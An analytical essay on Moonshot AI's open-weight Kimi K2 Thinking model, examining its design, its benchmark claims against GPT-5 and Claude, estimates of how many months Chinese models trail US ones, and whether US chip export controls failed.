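# Kimi K2 Thinking and the dispute over how far China's open-weight AI trails the United States

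## What Kimi K2 Thinking is and what Moonshot claimed for it

Kimi K2 Thinking is a large language model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. It is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters (the roughly one trillion numbers that training produced) and run or modify it on their own machines, though Moonshot has not released the training data. Its American rivals, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, are closed, so customers can use them only through the developers' own services or licensed hosts. Kimi K2 Thinking is also a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before answering. Moonshot announced that it matched or beat the American models on several benchmarks, the standard sets of problems used to score models. If that was right, a Chinese model that anyone could download had reached the frontier, the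 level of the most capable models of the day.

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. Since then, a "DeepSeek moment" has meant a cheaply trained Chinese model challenging the Western market leaders, as in Semafor's *Chinese AI startup's low-cost model challenges US competitors* (2025). Thomas Wolf, co-founder of Hugging Face, the website where developers share open models and datasets, asked whether Kimi K2 Thinking was another one, and whether to expect one "every couple of months now", according to The Star's *Why new model of China's Moonshot AI stirs 'DeepSeek moment' debate* (2025). Interconnect's *Kimi Kimi on the Wall* pointed out that Moonshot had also followed DeepSeek's order of releases. DeepSeek released a large base model, V3, at Christmas 2024 and a reasoning model built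 on it a month later. Moonshot did the same with Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K2 Thinking in November. A reported training cost of $4.6 million strengthened the resemblance, though Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said it "is not an official number", according to Lv's *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (2025).

The public reaction to K2 Thinking was smaller than the reaction to R1. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had predicted this for the base model in July, in Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*. He argued that R1 caught on far outside the field because it was the first model to show users its reasoning, and that by mid-2025 the public also knew a final training run could be cheap. Visible reasoning and cheap training runs were both familiar by November. Thorbecke (2025), in *Are DeepSeek Moments the New Normal?*,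 wrote that K2 Thinking "went viral in tech circles", a narrower audience than R1's.

Yang founded Moonshot in March 2023 with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, friends from Tsinghua University, and its backers include Alibaba and Tencent. Its July model, Kimi K2, was "non-thinking", meaning it answered without first working through a long chain of reasoning, and Lambert already considered it the best open model by a clear margin. K2 Thinking has the same architecture and number of parameters, according to *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025), a write-up by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. The July technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), by Moonshot's Kimi Team, therefore explains most of the newer model's design. How Moonshot then taught the model to reason is much less clear, since the company has not disclosed its specific methods or data.

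### How the model works

Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model. All but one of its 61 layers contain 384 small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step that picks 8 of them for each token. One more expert in each of these layers runs for every token. Each token therefore uses only about 32 billion of the model's trillion parameters, or about 3%. This design provides the capacity of a very large model with roughly the arithmetic of a small one. It does not save memory, because the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to be loaded.

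Moonshot made K2 sparser than DeepSeek-V3, with 54% more parameters but 13% fewer active ones. *Kimi K2* reports small-scale experiments in which adding experts while holding the active parameters fixed kept lowering the model's prediction error. At the ratio Moonshot chose, 48 experts for each one in use, training reached the same error with 1.69 times less computation than at a ratio of 8 and 1.15 times less than at a ratio of 32. Most of the saving came from raising the ratio from 8 to 32, and Moonshot stopped at 48 because sparser models are harder to run.

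Moonshot also halved the number of attention heads, the parts of each layer that relate a token to the ones before it, from DeepSeek's 128 to 64. With 128,000 tokens of text, using 128 heads would have increased the computation needed to run the model by 83%. In tests, the larger number reduced prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%, too little to justify the extra computation in a model meant for long tasks.

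K2 Thinking is designed for long tasks. It reasons between tool calls, which are steps in which it runs a search, a program or a browser and reads the result, so it can change its plan after a disappointing search. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot AI claimed that the model could make up to 200 to 300 calls in a row without human help, and gave the example of a PhD-level mathematics problem that took 23 rounds of reasoning and tool use. Moonshot said earlier models lose track of the task after 30 to 50 calls. The context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, is 256,000 tokens, which the transcript of a long search can fill.

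Some of this ability comes from the base model, Kimi K2. To train it, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real software tools and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones, had simulated users and agents work with them, and used another model to grade the attempts. Only the successful attempts went into training. For coding tasks, the team used real environments where it could run tests to check whether a program worked.

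K2 Thinking's very long runs of tool calls were less novel than the announcement suggests. Lambert noted in Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking* that they were already fairly standard in closed models such as OpenAI's o3, and that the behaviour tends to emerge by itself when developers train a model by trial and error on search problems. K2 Thinking was, however, one of the first open models to show this behaviour. To get its results, it generated about twice as many tokens as GPT-5 on the same tests, according to Artificial Analysis.

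Finally, Moonshot released the model with most of its weights in INT4, a number format that gives each weight one of sixteen possible values and takes half a byte to store. Developers often compress finished models this way, but reasoning models tend to perform worse afterward because they generate so much text that small errors can add up. Moonshot therefore simulated the rounding during the later stages of training (quantization-aware training), so that the model learned to work with coarse weights. The company reports roughly double the generation speed. The developer Willison (2025) noted in *Kimi K2 Thinking* on the day of release that the download was 594 gigabytes, down from 1.03 terabytes for Kimi K2. Another developer ran it on two high-end Mac desktops at about 15 tokens a second. Moonshot ran all its benchmarks on the compressed version, so the scores apply to the model that people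 can download.

### The scores

Moonshot led with three numbers: 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, 60.2% on BrowseComp and 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified.

Moonshot's clearest win was on BrowseComp, a test of persistence in web search. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes its 1,266 questions as having short answers that are easy to check but very hard to find. GPT-5 scored 54.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 24.1%, against a human baseline of 29.2%.

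SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real reported bugs in open-source software and checks the fix with the project's own tests. K2 Thinking trailed both GPT-5, at 74.9%, and Claude, at 77.2%. The scores are only loosely comparable, because GPT-5's comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), while Moonshot tested its own model with its own harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, prompts and limits. CAISI, the US government's testing body within NIST, later measured K2 Thinking at 56.2% with a different setup.

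The results in Moonshot's full table, which DeepInfra's *Kimi K2 Thinking* reproduces, are more modest than the headlines. The table has 24 rows, excluding those for a "heavy" mode that runs eight attempts at once and merges them. K2 Thinking beats GPT-5 in 10 rows and Claude in 16, but it beats both in only 6, three of which are search tests. Claude leads in most of the software engineering rows. GPT-5 leads in competitive programming, in most of the mathematics and, by nine points, in answering health questions. Many of the margins are tiny, such as on one mathematics contest where GPT-5 scored 94.6% and K2 Thinking 94.5%.

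So the claim that K2 Thinking "matched or beat GPT-5 on several benchmarks" is accurate, but GPT-5 could still be the better model on most of them. Some of the press claimed much more. VentureBeat's *Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking emerges as leading open source AI* concluded that the gap between closed and open models had "effectively collapsed" for high-end reasoning and coding. It said, as part of its evidence, that K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 by 85.7% to 84.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but Moonshot's table shows those scores reversed, with GPT-5 ahead.

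### What 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam meant

The most widely repeated score was on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and it depends heavily on the test conditions. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark of 2,500 questions written by subject experts, after older tests had become too easy. They excluded any question that the leading models of the time could already answer, and wanted questions that a quick internet search would not settle. Some questions include an image.

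K2 Thinking cannot read images, so Moonshot tested it only on the text questions, of which there are 2,158 according to *ReThinker* (2026). It scored 44.9%, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5 when Moonshot ran that model on the text questions. Moonshot did not use the 35.2% OpenAI had reported for GPT-5 with tools, which would have been an unfair comparison because that score covered the full set. The Star repeated the 44.9% and 41.7% scores but described the test as the full 2,500 questions.

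Moonshot itself tested GPT-5, a competitor's model, but OpenAI's own result allows a rough check. OpenAI reported 35.2% on the full 2,500 questions, or 880 correct answers. Even if all 880 had been text questions, GPT-5 would have scored 40.8% on the text subset, which is less than Moonshot gave it. So Moonshot's setup does not seem to have held GPT-5 back. For Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, Moonshot's run produced 38.6%, but Moonshot's table gives xAI's own higher figure of 41.0%. If every image question is counted as a wrong answer for K2 Thinking, its score on the full exam would be about 38.8%, above OpenAI's full-exam figure for GPT-5 and level with xAI's for Grok 4.

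A bigger worry is leaked answers. The exam's questions are public, and a model with a browser may find them along with their solutions. Moonshot AI therefore blocked access to Hugging Face during the test, and disclosed that without the block its model scored 51.3%. It deserves credit for reporting the lower number. But access to that one website raised the score by 6.4 points, twice the lead over GPT-5, and blocking it does nothing about copies elsewhere on the web. A lead of 3.2 points, or about 70 questions, is weak evidence of parity when a single setting in the test harness can change the score by more.

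Without tools the order changes.

| Conditions | Measured or published by | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions, tools, Hugging Face blocked | Moonshot AI | 44.9% | 41.7% | 38.6% |
| Text questions, tools, no block | Moonshot AI | 51.3% | – | – |
| Full set, tools | OpenAI and xAI | – | 35.2% | 38.6% |
| Text questions, no tools | Moonshot's model card, via DeepInfra | 23.9% | 26.3% | 25.4% |
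| No tools | Artificial Analysis | 22.3% | 26.5% | 23.9% |

In both Moonshot's model card and the outside test, K2 Thinking came third, two to four points behind GPT-5. *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights* shows the outside scores side by side. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists GPT-5 at 25%, which is consistent with these results.

Access to tools is by far the likeliest explanation for the gap between Moonshot's 44.9% and the 23.9% that an outside source showed on 9 November. Moonshot tested the model with a search engine, a browser and a code interpreter to get 44.9%. Its model card gives exactly 23.9% for the text questions without tools, and Artificial Analysis got nearly the same result. The outside source's test conditions are not certain. There are good reasons to be wary of self-reported scores, but this gap does not support the early sceptical reading that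 Moonshot's score fell because someone else ran the test.

Tools helped some models much more than others. In Moonshot's tests, they raised K2 Thinking's score by 21 points, GPT-5's by about 15, Claude's by 12 and DeepSeek-V3.2's by half a point. A browser is evidently of little use to a model that hasn't learned to work with one, and Moonshot had trained K2 Thinking to do so. Moonshot's harness may also have suited its own model best, and the check on GPT-5's score doesn't cover Claude or DeepSeek. The reasoning limits also differed. Moonshot capped the model at 96,000 tokens of reasoning per question without tools, but allowed up to 120 steps of 48,000 tokens each with them, a limit 60 times as high.

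K2 Thinking reached parity on this exam with a full set of tools and a very large amount of computation. The chat version on Moonshot's website that month had fewer tools and called them less often, and Moonshot AI warned in a footnote that this version might not reproduce the benchmark scores.

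## How far behind American models was it?

In the first week after Kimi K2 Thinking's release, people who follow the field closely reached very different verdicts on it. Results from Artificial Analysis supported the case for near parity. The firm runs ten benchmarks itself and combines the results into an Intelligence Index, on which the model scored 67, one point below GPT-5 and above every other closed model. The next-best open-weight models scored 61. Kimi K2 Thinking did best on a simulated customer service job, where it had to use software tools to solve callers' problems. It scored 93%, the highest result the firm had measured. It did less well at programming, finishing second, sixth and seventh on the three coding tests.

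Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, put the gap in raw performance at "4-6+ months", counting models that American labs had trained but not yet released. He argued that Chinese labs release models soon after finishing them, while Anthropic sometimes takes months and OpenAI is probably in between. When progress is fast, labs that release sooner look better. But he also wondered whether models that the public cannot use should matter.

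Sceptics accepted that it was a good model but doubted that its scores would carry over to ordinary use. Users had said oddly little about it for a supposed rival to GPT-5. Lambert said one reason to expect a shortfall was that the big closed labs keep many private tests of common user tasks, while Chinese labs did not yet have the feedback to build their own. He thought they would get it, as Alibaba's Qwen team had over the previous year. The model was also slow on Moonshot's standard service, which produced about 8 tokens a second. Running the whole index on that service cost $356, about 2.5 times less than with GPT-5. The faster service produced about 50 tokens a second, but running the index on it cost $1,172, more than with GPT-5.

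### The US government's tests

CAISI found that K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released but still trailed the leading American models. CAISI's results, given as percentages, include scores for Anthropic's Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, an open-weight model from August 2025.

| Benchmark | Area | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 50.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 36.7 |
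| Cybench | Cyber | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 89.3 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge, many languages | 83.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Science | 83.8 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 93.1 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 84.3 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 77.6 |

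How far K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 depended almost entirely on the subject. It was slightly ahead on one mathematics contest and half a point behind on general knowledge, but it solved little more than half as many of Cybench's hacking challenges. Its results against Opus 4, which was five and a half months older, varied even more by subject. K2 Thinking won by 5 to 18 points in science and mathematics but lost on all three cyber and software tests. Those three tests require long stretches of work with tools, which Moonshot had advertised as the model's strength.

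CAISI described K2 Thinking as "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1 across all domains, and singled out cyber and mathematics. But in CAISI's own table, the three largest gains over V3.1 are in those two domains: 13.8 points on CVE-Bench and about 7 on each mathematics test. On SMT, the model halved the share of wrong answers. Among the cyber and mathematics tests, only Cybench, with no gain, fits CAISI's description. The gains in software engineering and general knowledge are all below 1.5 points. On a simple average of the eight tests, K2 Thinking closed a third of the distance between V3.1 and GPT-5, so "modest" is fair overall, but CAISI was mostly wrong about where the model improved.

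CAISI's 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified and Moonshot's 71.3% can both be right, because they came from different test harnesses. A model that runs out of steps, for example, fails the task even if it would have fixed the bug with twice as many. GPT-5 also scored lower in CAISI's test, at 63.0% compared with 74.9% in OpenAI's. It dropped 12 points and K2 Thinking dropped 15, so most of K2 Thinking's drop probably comes from CAISI's setup. But its larger drop widens its deficit against GPT-5 from 3.6 points to 6.8.

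### How long a task it could manage

METR, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the AI usually works several times faster.

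K2 Thinking had a time horizon of 58 minutes, compared with 2 hours 18 minutes for GPT-5. At 80% reliability, the figures were 12 and 27 minutes. The closest American model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 56 minutes, which had been released more than eight months before K2 Thinking, in February 2025. OpenAI's o3, released that April, was well ahead of both at 94 minutes.

These numbers are rough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives an interval of 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5's original figure and 28 to 94 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and Kimi's is presumably about as wide as Claude's. Much of that uncertainty is about how a model would do on different tasks, but Kimi and GPT-5 were tested on the same ones, so their ranking is more certain than the overlapping intervals suggest. However, few of those tasks fell in the range between the two models' time horizons. *How to game the METR plot*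 counted only 14 that take people between one and four hours, and argued that solving one or two more can raise a model's horizon significantly. METR later raised GPT-5's figure to 214 minutes using a larger set of tasks, but it did not retest Kimi, so the fair comparison is still with GPT-5's older figure of 138 minutes.

METR also had to run K2 Thinking through an outside host, Novita AI, because it keeps many of its tasks private and needs a host that stores no data. *How far behind are open models?*, by the team behind the coding benchmark WeirdML, points out that hosts sometimes serve open models with subtle faults. Any such fault would make K2 Thinking look further behind than it is.

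Kimi was cheap enough to run several times on the same task, but this would help little with longer tasks. A LessWrong user, louismegatron, first calculated from METR's data that two runs would usually be enough to match the American models. After other users objected, louismegatron checked the results task by task and found that beyond a certain length K2 Thinking failed almost every time, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could still succeed.

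### Turning scores into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on a single scale, even when they have not all taken the same tests. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains the method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* For each benchmark, Epoch AI estimates how capable a model must be to score 50% and how steeply scores rise around that point. It then gives each model the capability score that best predicts its results.

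In Epoch AI's table, K2 Thinking scores 145.05. The first American model above it is o3, at 146.76. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, 204 days (6.7 months) before K2 Thinking came out on 6 November.

Epoch gives K2 Thinking's score an interval of 142.80 to 146.99. At the bottom of that range, the earliest American model with a higher score would be Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 25 March, and the lag would be 226 days, or 7.4 months. At the top, it would be Grok 4, from 9 July, and the lag would be 120 days, or 3.9 months. The true uncertainty is wider because the American scores have intervals too.

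Alibaba's Qwen3 thinking model, released on 25 July, had already reached K2 Thinking's level on Epoch's index, with a score of 145.26. The best Chinese score had therefore hardly moved in more than three months, while the best American score had risen from Grok 4's 147.42 to GPT-5's 150.00. Artificial Analysis, however, put K2 Thinking ten points ahead of the same Qwen model. Tool use probably explains part of the disagreement, because the firm's ten tests include the customer service task on which K2 Thinking did well.

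All of these lags look backward, measuring how long ago American models reached the level that a Chinese model has just reached. A forward-looking gap measures how long Chinese labs take to reach today's American level, and nobody can know it until they do. By Epoch AI's 2026 scores, Chinese labs took about eight months to match GPT-5. The first Chinese models to score above it, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, both date from 20 April 2026, more than five months after Moonshot announced that K2 Thinking matched or beat GPT-5 on several benchmarks. The Chinese lab Z.ai had come within a tenth of a point of GPT-5 two weeks before those models.

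### Why the estimates disagree

Most of the disagreement is over which tasks should count. K2 Thinking had arguably caught up in mathematics and web search, but it was arguably most of a year behind in hacking and long programming jobs. An overall index has to weigh these tasks against each other, and there is no neutral way to do that.

Public and private tests also give different results. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, set score thresholds on each, mostly 5 percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open one passed each threshold. In 2026 the lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot download. This is good evidence for the sceptics' suspicion that open models do better on familiar tests than on new work, but the difference is probably overstated. Faulty hosting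 would affect the private tests most, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of them, FrontierMath, which could make closed models appear to pass thresholds too early.

Comparisons of released models also leave out the models that labs have yet to release. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 a week after K2 Thinking, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 on Epoch's index, four points above GPT-5. Google must have had it, or something close to it, when Artificial Analysis placed K2 Thinking one point behind the leader. Lambert had warned that Chinese labs look closer to the frontier than they are because they release models faster, and he was right in this case.

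Release dates are also a poor measure of when American developers had their models. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, four months before customers could use it. Measured from the announcement, K2 Thinking's lag would be 10.5 months instead of 6.7, although the model OpenAI released may have differed from the one it announced. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release.

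How to measure the lag depends on the question. A company choosing a model in November 2025 could ignore whatever Google had not yet released and compare only the available products. A government asking which country's labs could build the more capable system should also count unreleased models, so for its purposes any lag based on release dates is likely to be too short.

### From K2.5 to K3

The US-China gap and the open-closed gap are measured separately. The US-China gap compares each country's best models, whether or not anyone can download them. Epoch AI puts it at seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. K2 Thinking's lag of 6.7 months was therefore close to normal for a Chinese model, which is evidence against the claim that its release closed the gap. The open-closed gap compares the best downloadable models with the best closed ones, regardless of country.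 Epoch AI first estimated it at three months on average, and later at four months for the period since January 2026. The seven-month and four-month figures measure different gaps over different periods, so comparing them does not show that Chinese labs have nearly halved their lag.

The o3 calculation also works for Moonshot's later models, which are both Chinese and open-weight. The first three scores below are Epoch AI's 2026 estimates, which put K2 Thinking slightly higher than before but don't change its lag. The account scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's score from early results.

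| Model | Release | ECI | First American model above it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.6 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 6.7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 5.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 155.5 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 5.3 months |

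The lag seems to have shrunk by about a month and then stopped shrinking. This is uncertain because each score has an uncertainty interval wide enough to change the estimated lag by a couple of months.

Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, was the strongest evidence yet that China had caught up. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Using that firm's index, scaling01 calculated a lag of only a month and a half, or about three months based on the longer trend. But 24 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, and none covered cybersecurity or very long documents. Agentic work and short coding problems also make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, which tests very hard mathematics,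 K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. K3 may well have come within weeks of the frontier in everyday coding while remaining about five months behind overall.

Cloutier and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, are more impressed by the pace. On their tests, open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, but Kimi K2.6 took only 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. They argue that the catch-up time halves with each generation of AI. However, they measure from the first important model of each generation, and closed labs keep releasing newer ones. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 four days before K2.6 came out. Open models can therefore catch up with each of these first models sooner without getting any closer to the newest closed model. Lambert makes a similar point in Interconnects, where he says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because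 the best closed ones keep making more valuable tasks possible. Cloutier and colleagues also report that K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their own tests, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to the limits of benchmarks, which is similar to what sceptics had said about K2 Thinking.

Unreleased and restricted models also complicate the comparison in 2026. In April, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. By scaling01's estimate, it would score about 161 on Epoch's index, far above K3. Mythos Preview doesn't change K3's backward-looking lag, which depends only on older and weaker American models, but it does affect the forward-looking gap. If the trend among Chinese models continues, they will reach its level around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic did.

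## Does the model show that chip export controls failed?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the purpose is to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power needed to build and run frontier models. When K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, exporters needed a licence to sell Nvidia's best chips to China, or to a Chinese company's operations elsewhere, and officials would normally refuse one. But the rules covered shipments of chips, so a Chinese lab could still rent the same chips in a foreign data centre.

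The US government then loosened the policy. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials would consider applications for chips of that class case by case. Exporters could send China at most half as many of each chip as they had shipped to American customers.

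Few H200s reached mainland China, mostly because Beijing limited imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. By November, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, but about 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips without giving a reason.

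That same week the US moved to restrict rentals of computing power to Chinese companies. Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides Chinese companies with "significant" computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s.

K2 Thinking came before all of these changes, so it can only be evidence about the older rules.

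### The case that the controls backfired

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, was the best-known critic of the controls. In its story on K2 Thinking's launch, SiliconANGLE (2025) repeated his May 2025 remark that Chinese researchers "will use the second-best" and that the controls "gave them the spirit". On this view, Chinese labs will build strong models despite the controls, which push them to use chips more efficiently and buy from Chinese chipmakers. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

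Huang had an obvious commercial interest, but K2 Thinking fits part of his argument. It has few active parameters, half as many attention heads as DeepSeek's model, and 4-bit weights. *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights* notes that low precision lets the model run on cheaper and more widely available chips, which is especially useful in China. It is much less clear whether the controls caused any of these design choices, because computing power is expensive for everyone. OpenAI, which has no trouble buying Nvidia chips, also used a mixture of experts and 4-bit weights in the open models it released in August 2025.

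Beijing's handling of the H200 supports Huang's prediction that China would develop alternatives. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. But this undermines Huang's remedy, because Nvidia can't keep a market whose government rejects its chips even when they are legal.

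### What $4.6 million pays for

The strongest-sounding evidence that the controls failed was K2 Thinking's reported training cost. CNBC (2025) put it at $4.6 million, citing one unnamed source, and said it could not verify the figure.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 32 billion | Moonshot's technical report |
| Training text | 15.5 trillion tokens | Moonshot's technical report |
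| Operations per active parameter per token | 6 | Standard approximation |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Product of the three rows above |
| Working speed of one chip | 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | Assumption |
| Chip time | 2.1 million hours | Compute divided by speed |
| Rent | $2 per chip-hour | Assumption |
| Cost | $4.1 million | Chip time multiplied by rent |

The six operations for each active parameter are a multiplication and an addition to process a token, and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change. The assumed speed is about 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H800, the chip Moonshot uses.

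The estimate would be $8.3 million if the chips ran a quarter slower and cost $3 an hour, and $2.5 million if they ran a quarter faster and cost $1.50. The reported $4.6 million is therefore believable as the cost of renting chips for one successful training run of the base model, Kimi K2.

The calculation does not show what Moonshot spent on the model, because it leaves out the later training that taught the model to reason, the small experiments before the main run, failed attempts, the generation of training data, and salaries. It also prices the chips as if Moonshot had rented them by the hour on an open market. In Moonshot's question session on Reddit in November 2025, Yang said the cost was hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments", according to Lv. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 was also a rental price for chip time and left out research and earlier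 experiments.

Even if the final training run was as cheap as claimed, that is weak evidence about whether the controls work. About 2,000 chips could finish 2.1 million chip-hours in six weeks, and no plausible export control would keep a country of China's size from assembling 2,000 chips. The November 2026 rule would not prevent such a run either, because the 760 H200s that a foreign data centre may provide without a licence could complete it in under four months at the speed assumed above.

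### Sixteen times less compute than GPT-5

Epoch AI estimates that K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, somewhat more than the calculation above gives for the base model alone. It estimates that GPT-5 took about 16 times as much, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but labels that figure speculative.

Both sides can use this ratio. Huang's side can argue that Moonshot came close to GPT-5 with a sixteenth of the computation, so denying it chips achieved little. Supporters of the controls can argue that Moonshot was limited to a sixteenth of the computation and its model did worse on most tests. The ratio can't settle the matter because it doesn't show why Moonshot used less. Money is one possible reason. The Star put Moonshot's valuation in November 2025 at $3.3 billion, when OpenAI's was about $500 billion. A company that small might have trained a model of this size even if it could have bought any chip.

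The ratio also leaves out the computing power used to find the methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that modern language models, scaling laws (the rules for predicting how much a bigger training run will help) and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which have far more chips than most labs. According to the paper, there is no reason to expect labs with little compute to find new methods much faster, and they are more likely to be slower. They can still copy methods that others find. K2 Thinking may therefore have been cheap partly because American labs had already paid for the experiments. If so, its price reflects the cost of following other labs and is a poor guide to the cost of leading.

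### Serving users

A better argument for the controls is that they limit how many chips Chinese companies can get. A training run needs a few thousand chips for a few weeks, but serving each additional user takes chips for as long as that person uses the model. Processing a token takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on it, so once Moonshot had served about 47 trillion tokens, serving users would have taken as much computation as training the base model. Agents that make hundreds of tool calls use tokens quickly.

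Nathan Lambert held a similar view when K2 Thinking launched, though he was not defending the controls. He expected the ability to train leading models to spread around the world, and thought that access to chips for inference (running a model for its users) would decide who could compete. He wrote in Interconnects that he had also heard Kimi's servers were "already totally overwhelmed".

Moonshot's service has shown signs of a shortage ever since. At launch, the standard version ran at 8 tokens a second and cost $2.50 per million output tokens, while a faster version cost $8. A provider short of chips can put more users on each one, which slows the service, and charge extra for a less crowded version. In July 2026, days after releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions. By November it was looking for capacity in European data centres, mainly to serve users, according to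 Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

The halt in subscriptions is the strongest of these signs, since a company turns away paying customers only when it has to. Still, any lab can run short of computing capacity after a popular launch, and slow responses alone could reflect a choice to keep prices low. Evidence about the country as a whole is more useful. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

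I find it hard to square that 7% with the claim that the controls had no effect.

The comparison has two weaknesses. It counts only domestic data centres, so it misses the chips Chinese labs use abroad. Beijing has also caused part of the shortage since early 2026. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could, in principle, repeat Kimi K2's base training run in under four hours.

Because K2 Thinking's weights are open, anyone with enough chips can host it, including American companies that buy freely from Nvidia. A shortage of chips for Moonshot's own servers therefore reduces its revenue and user feedback, but limits the use of its models much less.

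### Older, rented and smuggled chips

A third group of critics thinks the controls are sound in principle but let some chips through. K2 Thinking's hardware is a mild example. The Kimi team said on Reddit that it used H800s linked by InfiniBand, a fast networking system. Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips to comply with the 2022 rules. The US banned its sale there in October 2023. Training a model on H800s two years later doesn't prove that Moonshot broke the rules, because a stock of chips can stay useful that long after a ban.

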